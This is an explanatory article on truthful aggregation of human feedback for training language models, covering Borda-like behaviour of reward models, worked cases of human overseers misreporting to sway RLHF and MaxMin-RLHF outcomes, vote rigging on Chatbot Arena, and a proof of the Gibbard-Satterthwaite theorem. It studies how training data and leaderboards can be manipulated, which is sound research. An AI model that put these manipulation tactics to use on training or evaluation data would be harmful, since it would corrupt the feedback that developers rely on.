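# Truthful aggregation of human feedback on AI outputs when overseers can misreport

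## How overseers' rankings become a choice of output

Truthful aggregation of human feedback is the problem of combining several people's judgments of an AI model's outputs so that none of them gains by reporting a judgment they do not hold. The problem arises because developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely on people to tell them which answers are better. An overseer is anyone whose judgments help decide which outputs a developer selects or reinforces. Researchers also call overseers labelers, annotators or voters. Overseers disagree, and some care how the model turns out. An overseer who wants the model to favor one side of a political question might give a low rating to a fair answer that they privately think is good.

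The tools for studying this come from two older fields: social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and mechanism design, which studies how to write rules that produce a good result even when people act in their own interest. Their best-known joint result, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, implies that with three or more outputs no reasonable rule removes every incentive to misreport. Much of the later work therefore looks for special conditions under which overseers gain nothing by misreporting.

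### Where human judgments select outputs

The simplest case is picking the best of several answers. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model. In rejection sampling, a related technique, the developer trains the model further on its own highest-scoring answers.

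A developer choosing which answers to train on can keep the top answer to each prompt, or pool the answers to all prompts and keep the k best. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Keeping the best answer per prompt gives every prompt one training example, including a prompt whose best answer scores only 0.6. Keeping the best five overall drops that prompt and takes two answers, scored 0.9 and 0.7, from another. A developer can also select a fixed number of answers to show the user. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest selecting, say, three answers that together represent what people want and merging them into one bulleted reply.

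In filtering, someone accepts or rejects each answer on its own, so all or none of them might pass. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat applications collect such judgments. OpenAI trained several early versions of GPT-3 partly on model samples that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

In best-of-N and rejection sampling the scores usually come from a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgments, so overseers act on the outputs at one remove. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also works through a reward model. Overseers see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model r to these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Fitting r requires an assumption about how rewards relate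 to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that an overseer prefers output y to output y′ as

Pr(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

The modelled probability that an overseer prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, and the higher-reward answer is preferred with probability of about 0.73 when the gap is 1 and about 0.88 when it is 2. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. The trained model, called a policy in reinforcement learning, assigns probabilities to the possible answers for each prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the penalty for drift is weak, even a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability from one answer to another. Small errors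 in combining people's judgments can therefore become large ones in the finished model.

Developers now also use AI models as judges. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

### Different wants and pooled information

Suppose 60 percent of overseers' choices favor y over y′. With no other data, the Bradley-Terry fit gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Two different groups could have produced this gap. In one, everyone wants the same thing, for example the correct dose in a medical answer, and each person spots the right answer six times in ten. In the other, six people in ten firmly want a blunt answer and four firmly want a gentle one.

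Adding overseers to the medical group makes its majority much more accurate. If its members err independently, the majority vote of 101 of them will be right about 98 percent of the time. On the question of tone, adding overseers only gives a more precise measure of the split, and somebody still has to decide how to account for the preferences of the four in ten in the minority. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard reward modeling treats both groups like the medical one, assuming that annotators are interchangeable and that disagreement is noise around a shared truth.

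Social choice theory has a branch for each aim. Work on "epistemic" voting assumes that a right answer exists and designs rules to recover it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies that idea to labeling training data, while noting that a social choice view also shows how subjective many labels are. The two aims also create different incentives. People who all want the correct dose to win have little reason to hide what they believe, and the usual worry is that they are careless or mistaken. Someone who wants blunt answers when others want something else may benefit from misreporting, even if they are careful and well informed. The theory of truthful rules deals mainly with such conflicts.

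### Profiles and selection rules

The formal model has n overseers and a set X of m outputs. Overseer i has a true ranking ≻ᵢ of the outputs, without ties. ABC stands for the ranking that puts A over B and B over C. A profile P = (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ) lists one reported ranking for each overseer. A selection rule f assigns every profile P a result f(P), which may be one output, a set of k outputs or a trained policy. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, uses the traditional name "social choice function" for a rule that picks a single winner.

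The preference domain is the set of preferences that overseers might hold. Three outputs can be ranked in six ways, so if the domain contains every ranking, five overseers can produce 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles. A rule has to assign an output to each profile in advance.

In the basic form of RLHF that Conitzer and colleagues describe, a single evaluator ranks the answers to each prompt, and the developer combines different people's preferences only later, by fitting one reward model to everybody's data. They propose instead that a jury rank the answers to each prompt, and that the jurors' rankings be combined by an explicit rule before the model is fitted. Some developers already do something similar. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice for each comparison.

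Plurality and the Borda count are two familiar examples of f. Plurality chooses the output that the most overseers rank first. The Borda count, which reward-model fitting resembles, gives an output m − 1 points for each overseer who ranks it first, m − 2 for each who ranks it second, and so on down to 0, then chooses the output with the highest total. For example, three of five overseers might report ABC and the other two BCA.

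| Output | First places | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3×2 + 2×0 = 6 |
| B | 2 | 3×1 + 2×2 = 7 |
| C | 0 | 3×0 + 2×1 = 2 |

Plurality selects A and Borda selects B. Three overseers like A best, but the other two put it last, and nobody puts B last. Plurality counts only first places, so the two overseers' dislike of A doesn't lower A's score.

With more voters, three voting rules can each select a different output from the same rankings. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 people in which four report ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Borda selects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers those ballots to their next choice, so A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). It discards the narrowest majority,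 A's win over B, and selects B.

### Onto, dictatorial and strategyproof rules

Three properties carry most of the theory.

- A rule is onto if for every output x in X there is some profile P with f(P) = x. In words, no output is out of reach whatever the overseers report.
- A rule is dictatorial if there is an overseer i such that, for every profile P, f(P) is the output that i ranks highest among those the rule can ever select. The other reports make no difference.
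- A rule is strategyproof, or truthful, if for every overseer i, every true ranking ≻ᵢ, every alternative report ≻ᵢ′ and every list P₋ᵢ of the others' reports, f(≻ᵢ, P₋ᵢ) ⪰ᵢ f(≻ᵢ′, P₋ᵢ). The symbol ⪰ᵢ means that overseer i likes the left-hand result at least as much as the right-hand one. In words, an overseer can never get a result they prefer by misreporting.

Strategyproofness is demanding because a single case in which an overseer gains by lying disqualifies a rule. With five overseers and three outputs, there are 194,400 cases to check (5 overseers × 1,296 combinations of the others' reports × 6 true rankings × 5 possible lies). Under a strategyproof rule, an honest overseer doesn't need to guess what anyone else will report. But a group that coordinates its reports may still gain, because the definition only covers one person misreporting at a time.

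A rule that always returns A is strategyproof because no report changes the output, but it is not onto. A dictatorial rule is also strategyproof, because the dictator gets their favorite output by naming it and nobody else has any influence. When there are only two outputs and an odd number of overseers, majority vote is strategyproof and onto, and it has no dictator.

RLHF needs a slightly different definition, because overseers submit comparisons and the result is a policy. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each overseer i a personal reward function rᵢ. The overseer's utility from a policy π, written Jᵢ(π), is the average reward that π earns by rᵢ. Each overseer labels T comparisons. Honest labels are still somewhat random, since they follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for rᵢ, and a misreporting overseer labels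 as though they had some other reward function. Write π(honest) and π(misreport) for the policies that result from the two ways of labeling. Training is strategyproof if

E[Jᵢ(π(honest))] ≥ E[Jᵢ(π(misreport))]

for every overseer, every false reward function and all possible data from the others, where E denotes the average over the randomness in the labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare averages for a reason. If the definition let overseers flip individual labels after the fact, it would blur the line between manipulating the result and correcting a noisy label. They also define an approximate version, in which misreporting may raise an overseer's expected utility by at most a small amount ε. To judge how good the policy is for everyone, they use social welfare, the average of the overseers' utilities: W(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ(π).

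### The revelation principle

The revelation principle implies that if every rule based on rankings fails, no other procedure can succeed. This applies to procedures a developer might use instead of rankings, such as having overseers give star ratings, veto answers or vote in several rounds.

Take any procedure at all, and let g be the function that turns the overseers' actions into a result. Suppose each overseer, for each ranking they might hold, has a way of acting that is best for them whatever the others do. Call it sᵢ(≻ᵢ). The developer can now build a direct rule, one that asks only for rankings, by working out these actions on the overseers' behalf:

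f(P) = g(s₁(≻₁), …, sₙ(≻ₙ)).

If an overseer reports a false ranking ≻ᵢ′ to the direct rule f, the rule carries out sᵢ(≻ᵢ′) for them. They could have done the same under the original procedure, where it was no better for them than acting on their true ranking. So under f, reporting truthfully is at least as good for them as any false report, and when all overseers do so, f yields the same results as the original procedure.

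Lecture notes from Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) illustrate the construction with an auction. The highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid, so everyone does best to bid half of what the item is worth to them. In the direct version, bidders are asked to report their true values, and the mechanism halves each report to get the bid. The winner pays twice half of the second-highest value, which is the second-highest value, and no bidder gains by understating their value.

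By the revelation principle, if no strategyproof direct rule produces a given pattern of choices, then no procedure can produce it while also giving every overseer a best course of action that doesn't depend on what the others do. An impossibility proof about rankings therefore also applies to star ratings and multi-round votes. *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014) explains that a rule that is truthful for a large set of possible preferences stays truthful when some of them are removed, because there are fewer lies to guard against.

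Direct rules may still be impractical. Participants may want privacy, or may doubt that the operator will apply the rule as announced. A direct rule can also have other equilibria, where dishonest reporting is stable and leads to worse results, that a different procedure would avoid. And full preferences may be too complicated to communicate. This last problem is severe for language models because nobody can rank every answer a model might give, which is one reason overseers in RLHF compare only a few answers at a time.

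## When misreporting pays under current training methods

Some of the labels a developer collects will be wrong. The overseer may have made an honest mistake, not tried, wanted to damage the model, or misreported to get a result they preferred. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't help with another.

### Four sources of bad labels

Honest error is common. Stanford University's textbook lists fatigue over long labeling sessions as one cause. People also often have no settled opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that, for 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when experimenters had swapped their stated preferences, and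 that reward models learned from the resulting bad labels with no visible change in the standard metrics. Developers can respond by asking clearer questions, repeating questions and filtering the data. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) detected likely mislabels in a public dataset from Anthropic and found that models aligned better after those labels were removed.

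An annotator who earns the same for a careful label as for a random click has little reason to read two long answers, so the natural remedy for low effort is a contract that pays for quality.

Malicious corruption calls for limits on the damage that bad data can do. Researchers typically assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the data and can flip the labels, and in some versions alter the examples too. They then look for training methods that still work under the worst possible corruption of that fraction, without considering the attacker's motives.

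A strategic overseer misreports to make the model behave as they would like. Collecting more labels from them only gives a more precise measurement of preferences they don't hold. Consistency filters won't catch them either, because in the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues their data look exactly like those of an honest person with different tastes. Removing inconsistent annotators might even increase the strategic overseer's share of the data.

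A strategyproof rule removes a strategic overseer's incentive to misreport, but it doesn't protect against malice. Someone who really wants the model to give harmful answers can report that preference truthfully, and the rule will count it like any other.

### A profitable lie under the Borda count

In the earlier example, three of the five overseers have the ranking ABC and two have BCA, and the Borda count narrowly selects B. If one of the ABC overseers reports ACB instead, A still gets two points from this person, but B drops from one point to none and C rises from none to one.

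| Output | Points if all are honest | Points if one ABC overseer reports ACB |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

A and B tie. If ties go to the output that comes first in the alphabet, A wins, and the overseer gets their first choice instead of their second. If a coin toss settles ties, the overseer still gains, because A now wins half the time instead of never.

The lie works because the overseer knows, or guesses, that B is narrowly ahead and that C is too far behind to win. It can backfire when others do the same. If all three ABC overseers report ACB, the totals are 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B. The other two overseers can then report CBA, so that C wins with 7 points. Those two gain because they prefer C to A, while the three who ranked B last get the output they like least.

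Conitzer and colleagues note that overseers may have less incentive to manipulate when they don't know each other's preferences or the aggregation rule. They doubt that a developer can rely on this, and compare it to relying on obscurity for computer security. In their example with numerical ratings, two evaluators rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third evaluator reports 3, the average is 5, but reporting 0 brings it down to 4, which is closer to the rating that evaluator thinks is right.

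### Reward models rank outputs by Borda score

Nobody announces a Borda count when training a language model, but a standard reward model behaves like one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for data shaped by what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but that the reward model doesn't see. The identity of the overseer is one example. Write p(x, y) for the share of comparisons between x and y in which people choose x, with p(x, x) set to one half. The Borda score of an output is its average over all m outputs:

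BC(x) = (1/m) Σ_y p(x, y).

The Borda score BC(x) differs from the usual Borda count only by a scale factor and an added constant. By the theorem, the fitted reward r̂ ranks outputs in the same order as their Borda scores, meaning that r̂(x) > r̂(y) exactly when BC(x) > BC(y).

The reason lies in what it means to fit the Bradley-Terry model. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the model's predicted chance that x beats y is σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)). At the best fit, every output satisfies

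BC(x) = (1/m) Σ_y σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)) + c·r̂(x),

where c is a small positive number that comes from a penalty on large rewards. So the fit matches each output's average predicted win rate to its average observed win rate, apart from the small penalty term. The right-hand side rises with r̂(x), and therefore an output with a higher observed win rate must get a higher reward.

In the five-overseer example, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40 percent against A and all of them against C, for an average of 70 percent. C averages 20 percent. The reward model scores B highest, although A would beat either rival three to two in a straight vote. One ABC overseer can change this just by choosing C whenever the pair is B and C. That false answer lowers B's average to 60 percent, so the reward model now rates A and B equally.

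To prove the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random, and they let the fit assign any reward to any output. A real reward model is a neural network trained on limited data from many prompts, so the match should only be approximate. In their small synthetic experiment, the learned rewards agreed closely with the Borda scores and differed from average utility.

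That departure may give some overseers a further reason to misreport. An overseer's contribution to an output's Borda score is the fraction of outputs they like less than it, regardless of how much less. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. Reward learning drops the grant, even though mentioning it would give higher average utility. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover average utility. A student who cares strongly about the grant can't show how strongly by answering honestly, but could lower the rival content's score by marking it worse than answers they actually like less.

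Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to misreport from known results in social choice theory about the Borda count. They did not observe annotators misreporting. In a real system, the benefit of misreporting would also depend on the later stages of training. Halpern and colleagues point out that a response's gain in probability depends on the starting model as well as on its Borda score, so a successful lie may make a favored answer only somewhat more common.

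### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't remove the problem. DPO raises or lowers the probability of each answer relative to the starting model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with enough data, these proportional changes follow the order of the Borda scores, so the answer with the highest score gets the largest proportional increase. Stanford University's textbook describes the increase as proportional to the Borda score, but the paper proves only that the order is the same.

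In this version, an answer's score is its average win rate against answers sampled the way the developer sampled them for the dataset. The choice of comparisons therefore affects the result, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. The first type gives the answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward. Yet if the third answer's share of the sampled responses rises from 2 to 4 percent, with the other two equally common, DPO switches from favoring the second answer to favoring the first.

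The same thing happens with the five overseers. If A and B are equally common in the data and C makes up less than a fifth of it, A scores higher than B under honest reporting, and the ABC overseers have no need to lie. If C is more common than that, B scores higher than A, and they have a reason to lower B's score by misreporting. A developer who oversamples some kinds of answer, such as long or controversial ones, changes who gains from misreporting, probably without meaning to.

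### Lying to methods that model each overseer

Some newer methods estimate a separate reward function for each overseer, rather than pooling everyone's labels, and then combine these functions by an explicit rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that overseers can manipulate two of these methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF. Pessimistic Social Welfare searches for the policy with the highest welfare across overseers, using cautious estimates of their rewards. MaxMin-RLHF searches for the policy that is best for the worst-off overseer.

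Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples in which each answer has two measurable features and an overseer's reward is a weighted sum of them. To simplify the arithmetic, they assume enough data to estimate the reported weights exactly and leave out the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). Overseer 1 cares only about the first feature, so their true weights are (1, 0). Overseer 2 cares only about the second, so their true weights are (0, 1).

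| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Overseer 1, reported weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Overseer 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Average if overseer 1 misreports | 1/4 | 3/8 |

With honest reports, the method picks answer a, and overseer 1 gets a utility of 1/2. If overseer 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature, to which they are indifferent, their report makes answer a look worthless to them. The method then picks b, and their utility rises to 3/4. True social welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8, and overseer 2 bears the whole loss.

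For MaxMin-RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues change overseer 2's weights to (1/2, 1/2), which makes a worth 1/2 to them and b worth 3/8. Under honest reporting, the worst-off overseer gets 1/2 from a and 3/8 from b, so the method picks a. When overseer 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth 0 to them. The worst-off overseer still appears to get 3/8 from b, so the method picks b. Overseer 1 again goes from 1/2 to 3/4, because a rule that protects the worst off rewards people for appearing badly off.

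The 3/4 in the second case assumes that the policy always gives the same answer. If the policy can randomize between answers, MaxMin-RLHF responds to the report (1, −1) by giving b four times in seven, and overseer 1 gets about 0.64, still more than it would get by reporting honestly. With a milder lie, (1/2, −1/2), the method gives b every time and overseer 1 gets 3/4 again.

### Exaggerating a feature nobody values

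The losses so far are moderate, but in another construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a single strategic overseer destroys nearly all the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare could have delivered. A version with five overseers and three features shows how this can happen.

Four of the overseers care only about the first feature and have weights (1, 0, 0). The fifth cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1, 0). Nobody cares about the third, which might be whether the answer uses a numbered list. Answer a has features (0.99, 0, 0) and is worth 0.99 to each of the four and nothing to the fifth. Answer b has features (0, 0.1, 0.995) and is worth 0.1 to the fifth overseer and nothing to the rest. Average utility is about 0.79 under a and 0.02 under b, and with honest reports the method picks a.

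Suppose the method accepts weight vectors of length up to 4. The fifth overseer reports (0, 0, 4), claiming to care intensely about numbered lists. Answer b then appears to be worth 3.98 to them, slightly more than the 3.96 that a is worth to the other four combined, so the method picks b. The liar gains 0.1, and the other four lose the full 3.96. As the liar's true stake shrinks toward zero, so does total welfare under b, while welfare under a hardly changes.

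Under the Bradley-Terry model, an overseer who only answers comparisons can claim an intense preference by choosing the same output consistently. An honest overseer whose reward for b exceeds their reward for a by 0.1 would choose b about 52 percent of the time. One who labels as if the gap were 3.98 would choose b about 98 percent of the time, which looks to the developer like a firm preference.

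This worst case depends on the gap between ordinary preferences and the strongest preference the method accepts. If the method capped weight vectors at length 1, the fifth overseer could claim at most 0.995 for b, and a would win easily. A cap would not fix the earlier example with two overseers, though. Scaling the report (1, −1) down to length 1 gives weights of about (0.71, −0.71), and b still beats a by a total of 0.53 to 0.50. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that full strategyproofness greatly reduces welfare in the worst case, and they propose a median-based method as a compromise.

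### What happens when everyone exaggerates

One liar among honest people is a special case, because if misreporting pays, others may do it too. The question is then which reports everyone ends up making. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Battling Influencers Game*, study a model in which each participant reports a point within a bounded range. The result is a weighted sum of the reports plus a fixed background term, and each participant wants it to be as close as possible to their own target. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

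The main result is that if all the targets differ, then in every such equilibrium where people don't randomize, all participants except at most one exaggerate to the limit of the range. Someone whose report lies strictly inside the range could still move the outcome in either direction. In equilibrium they don't want to, so the outcome must already be at their target. It can't be at two different targets, so at most one person can report strictly inside the range.

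In an example with two participants, each reports a number from 0 to 6 and the result is the average. If one has a target below 3 and the other has a target above 3, the first will report 0 and the second will report 6, so the result is 3 whatever their exact targets are. If both targets are below 3, the participant with the higher one can get exactly what they want. If that participant's target is 2 and the other reports 0, they will report 4, which makes their target appear to be above the midpoint.

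Wu and colleagues then replaced the weighted sum with a simplified version of preference training. Two simulated participants each labeled 10,000 pairs of responses. Their true ideal points were −0.1 and 0.3, but they could label as if their ideal point were anywhere between −1 and 1. The participants took turns relabeling their data after seeing the trained result.

| Step | Participant 1 labels as | Participant 2 labels as | Trained result |
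|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.103 |
| Participant 1 responds | −0.536 | 0.3 | −0.101 |
| Participant 2 responds | −0.536 | 1 | 0.209 |
| Participant 1 responds | −1 | 1 | 0.024 |

After the last step, neither participant could improve their outcome. Most of the exaggeration canceled out, and the result moved only from 0.103 to 0.024, which helps the first participant and hurts the second. The labels were distorted much more. Two people with mild and fairly similar views produced labels that looked like those of two people at opposite extremes, and a developer who used them to measure how divided the overseers were would be badly misled.

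The participants in this experiment could see all the data and test the effect of a lie before telling it, which real overseers usually can't. But in the theoretical model, participants who don't know each other's targets can still reach an equilibrium by taking turns responding to each other's latest reports. In a variant where each person wants to push the result as far as possible in some direction, the most extreme report is best whatever anyone else does.

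### Evidence from leaderboards and Community Notes

There is less evidence about whether people act on these incentives than about the incentives themselves. Some of it comes from public leaderboards that rank language models by popular vote. On Chatbot Arena, the best known in early 2025, a visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A company or a fan might want to promote one model regardless of how good its answers are.

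*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates from an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena that, without bot protection and other defenses, roughly a thousand insincere votes could change the rankings. The researchers worked with the site's developers on countermeasures, which by their analysis make manipulation much more expensive. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran experiments on about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could be enough to raise a model's rank. Both studies measure how easily insincere votes could change the rankings, but neither counts the insincere votes people actually cast.

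Community Notes, a program on the social network X, offers records of real behavior. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. The system shows a note publicly if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) uses all the notes and ratings released between 2021 and 2025. A small minority of users supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings, and they were substantially more polarized than contributors overall. The researchers also reran the program's published algorithm with different pools of raters and found that a few people often determine whether a note appears.

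A rule that requires support from both sides gives each side something close to a veto. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analyzed 1.9 million notes, 135 million ratings, and ideological data on 13 countries. They attribute the weak moderation of polarizing content to the system's design. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) finds, in simulated data, that if 5 to 20 percent of raters act in bad faith, they can keep the helpful notes they target from appearing. It also cites reports that users have marked notes down for political reasons.

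These findings make misreporting plausible, but they don't show how common it is, because a partisan who sincerely finds a note unhelpful gives the same rating as one who finds it accurate and wants it hidden. Not every partisan gap comes from the raters. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* reports that Community Notes users flagged Republicans' posts as misleading more often than Democrats', and that biased rating does not explain the imbalance. A diverse group of raters judged 10 percent of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts helpful, against 7 percent for Democrats'.

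There appears to be no published measurement of strategic reporting by paid annotators, whose labels have trained many commercial models. The empirical work on them, including that of Ghafouri and colleagues, concerns unstable opinions and mistakes. I suspect strategic reporting is less common among them than among volunteers on a political platform, since an annotator who labels a tiny part of a large dataset has little influence and may never see the finished model. I am less confident of this for a small panel of experts, or for members of the public whom a developer invites to help decide how a model handles abortion or immigration. An experiment could test it by asking the same people to judge the same answers twice, once when their labels will affect a model they care about and once when they won't.

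## The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for choosing one output

Overseers can sometimes gain by lying under the Borda count, standard reward models and some methods that model each overseer separately. The same is true of plurality and instant runoff. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Mehlhorn, Cembrano and Shahkarami, 2025) gives an example in which nine people choose a meal. Four rank salad over pizza over burger, three rank burger over pizza over salad, and two rank pizza over burger over salad. When everyone votes honestly, salad wins under plurality with four votes. If the three burger supporters put pizza first instead, pizza wins with five, and they prefer pizza to salad. Under instant runoff, honest votes eliminate pizza, and burger then beats salad by five to four. If the four salad supporters put pizza first instead, pizza wins with six votes, and they prefer pizza to burger.

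In these cases a whole group lies, but they also show that one person can gain by lying. Both groups start from the result they like least, so if their members switch one at a time, the first person whose switch changes the winner gains from that switch alone.

People suspected long ago that every sensible rule has this weakness. Lederer (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*, recalls that Borda described his own method in 1784 as meant only for honest people. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, quotes Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson, who wrote in 1961, twelve years before the proof, that it seemed unlikely that any voting procedure could make insincere votes pointless in every case.

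### The theorem and its relation to Arrow's

**Theorem.** Suppose there are at least three outputs and each overseer may hold any strict ranking of them. Then every deterministic selection rule that is onto and strategyproof is dictatorial.

Gibbard published the first proof in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). The economist Mark Satterthwaite found the result independently and set it out in a discussion paper, *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1974), which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 1975.

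The theorem is closely related to an older one by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules that turn a profile into a complete group ranking. Arrow required that the group ranking put x over y if everyone prefers x to y, and that the group's order of x and y depend only on how each person orders those two. The second condition is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that satisfy both conditions copy the ranking of one fixed person.

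Gibbard showed that choosing just one output, instead of a complete group ranking, doesn't avoid Arrow's result. He did this by building a group ranking out of any strategyproof rule f. The group ranking places x above y if f selects x when both are moved to the top of every overseer's ranking, with each overseer's order of the two unchanged. As Vlek explains, Gibbard proved that this group ranking meets Arrow's conditions, so one person dictates it, and the same person dictates f. The economist William Vickrey had guessed in 1960 that strategyproofness and Arrow's independence condition were linked.

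### Strategyproofness implies monotonicity

The theorem also has a direct proof, which relies on a property called monotonicity rather than on Arrow's theorem. Suppose f selects x, and then one overseer changes their ranking but keeps every output that was below x below it. If f is monotonic, it still selects x. For example, if A wins when an overseer reports BAC, A must also win when they report ABC or ACB, since C is below A in all three.

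Every strategyproof rule is monotonic. To see why, suppose that x wins when overseer i reports the old ranking and that some other output y wins when they report the new one.

1. An overseer who truly holds the old ranking must prefer x to y, because otherwise they would gain by reporting the new one.
2. So y was below x in the old ranking, and by assumption it is still below x in the new one.
3. An overseer who truly holds the new ranking therefore prefers x to y, but gets y by being honest. They could get x by reporting the old ranking, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

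The Borda count fails this test. In the earlier example with three ABC and two BCA overseers, A wins on the alphabetical tie-break when one of the three falsely reports ACB. If that overseer switches back to ABC, A loses to B, even though it has not fallen below any other output in anyone's ranking.

### The proof for two overseers and three outputs

Two overseers ranking three outputs can produce 36 profiles. Each profile lists overseer 1's ranking first, so in (ABC, BAC) overseer 1 reports ABC and overseer 2 reports BAC. Let f be any rule that is onto and strategyproof, and therefore monotonic.

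**When both overseers rank the same output first, it wins.** Because f is onto, each output x wins at some profile. If we move x to the top of both rankings in that profile, x still wins by monotonicity. Any other profile with x at the top of both rankings differs only in the order of the outputs below x, so x wins there too.

**When both overseers prefer x to y, y loses.** Suppose y wins, and both overseers then move x to the top of their rankings. Output x was already above y, so y hasn't fallen below anything new and should still win. But both overseers now rank x first, so x wins, a contradiction.

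**If x wins at one profile where overseer 1 prefers x to y and overseer 2 prefers y to x, then y never wins at any such profile.** Suppose x won at one such profile and y at another. If we move the third output, z, to the bottom of both overseers' rankings in each profile, neither winner falls relative to any other output, so both should still win. But both profiles are now (xyz, yxz), and f can't select two different outputs from the same profile.

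Now consider (ABC, BAC). Both overseers prefer A to C, so f must select A or B. Suppose it selects A. Overseer 1 then wins the conflict "A over B", meaning that f never selects B when overseer 1 prefers A to B and overseer 2 prefers B to A.

This decision determines all the others. At (ABC, BCA), B loses because overseer 1 wins the conflict between A and B, and C loses because both overseers prefer B to C, so A wins. Overseer 2 prefers C to A in this profile, so overseer 1 also wins the conflict "A over C". The same reasoning, applied to four more profiles, settles every remaining conflict.

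| Conflict overseer 1 has already won | Profile | Output that loses because both overseers prefer another | Winner | Conflict overseer 1 now wins too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | (ABC, BCA) | C | A | A over C |
| A over B | (CAB, BCA) | A | C | C over B |
| A over C | (BAC, CBA) | A | B | B over C |
| C over B | (CBA, BAC) | A | C | C over A |
| B over C | (BCA, CAB) | A | B | B over A |

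Overseer 1 now wins every conflict. In any profile, overseer 1's favorite output x beats every other output y, either because overseer 2 also prefers x to y or because overseer 1 wins the conflict. So f always selects overseer 1's favorite, which makes overseer 1 a dictator.

If f had selected B at (ABC, BAC), overseer 2 would be the dictator by the same argument. Of the roughly 150 quadrillion (3³⁶) ways to assign one of three outputs to each of the 36 profiles, only the two dictatorships are both onto and strategyproof.

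### More outputs and more overseers

The argument hardly changes with more than three outputs. We move the two outputs in conflict to the top of both rankings instead of moving the third output to the bottom. In each profile in the table, we put the three relevant outputs above all the others, which then lose because both overseers rank them lower.

To extend the theorem to more overseers, Demuynck's *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* follows a 2001 proof by the economist Arunava Sen that adds them one at a time. Suppose the theorem holds for n − 1 overseers, and we have a strategyproof rule for n. If overseers 1 and 2 share a ballot that the rule counts twice, we get a rule for n − 1 participants. This new rule is also strategyproof, because a lie on the shared ballot amounts to two people with the same true ranking lying one after the other, and neither lie can improve the result for them.

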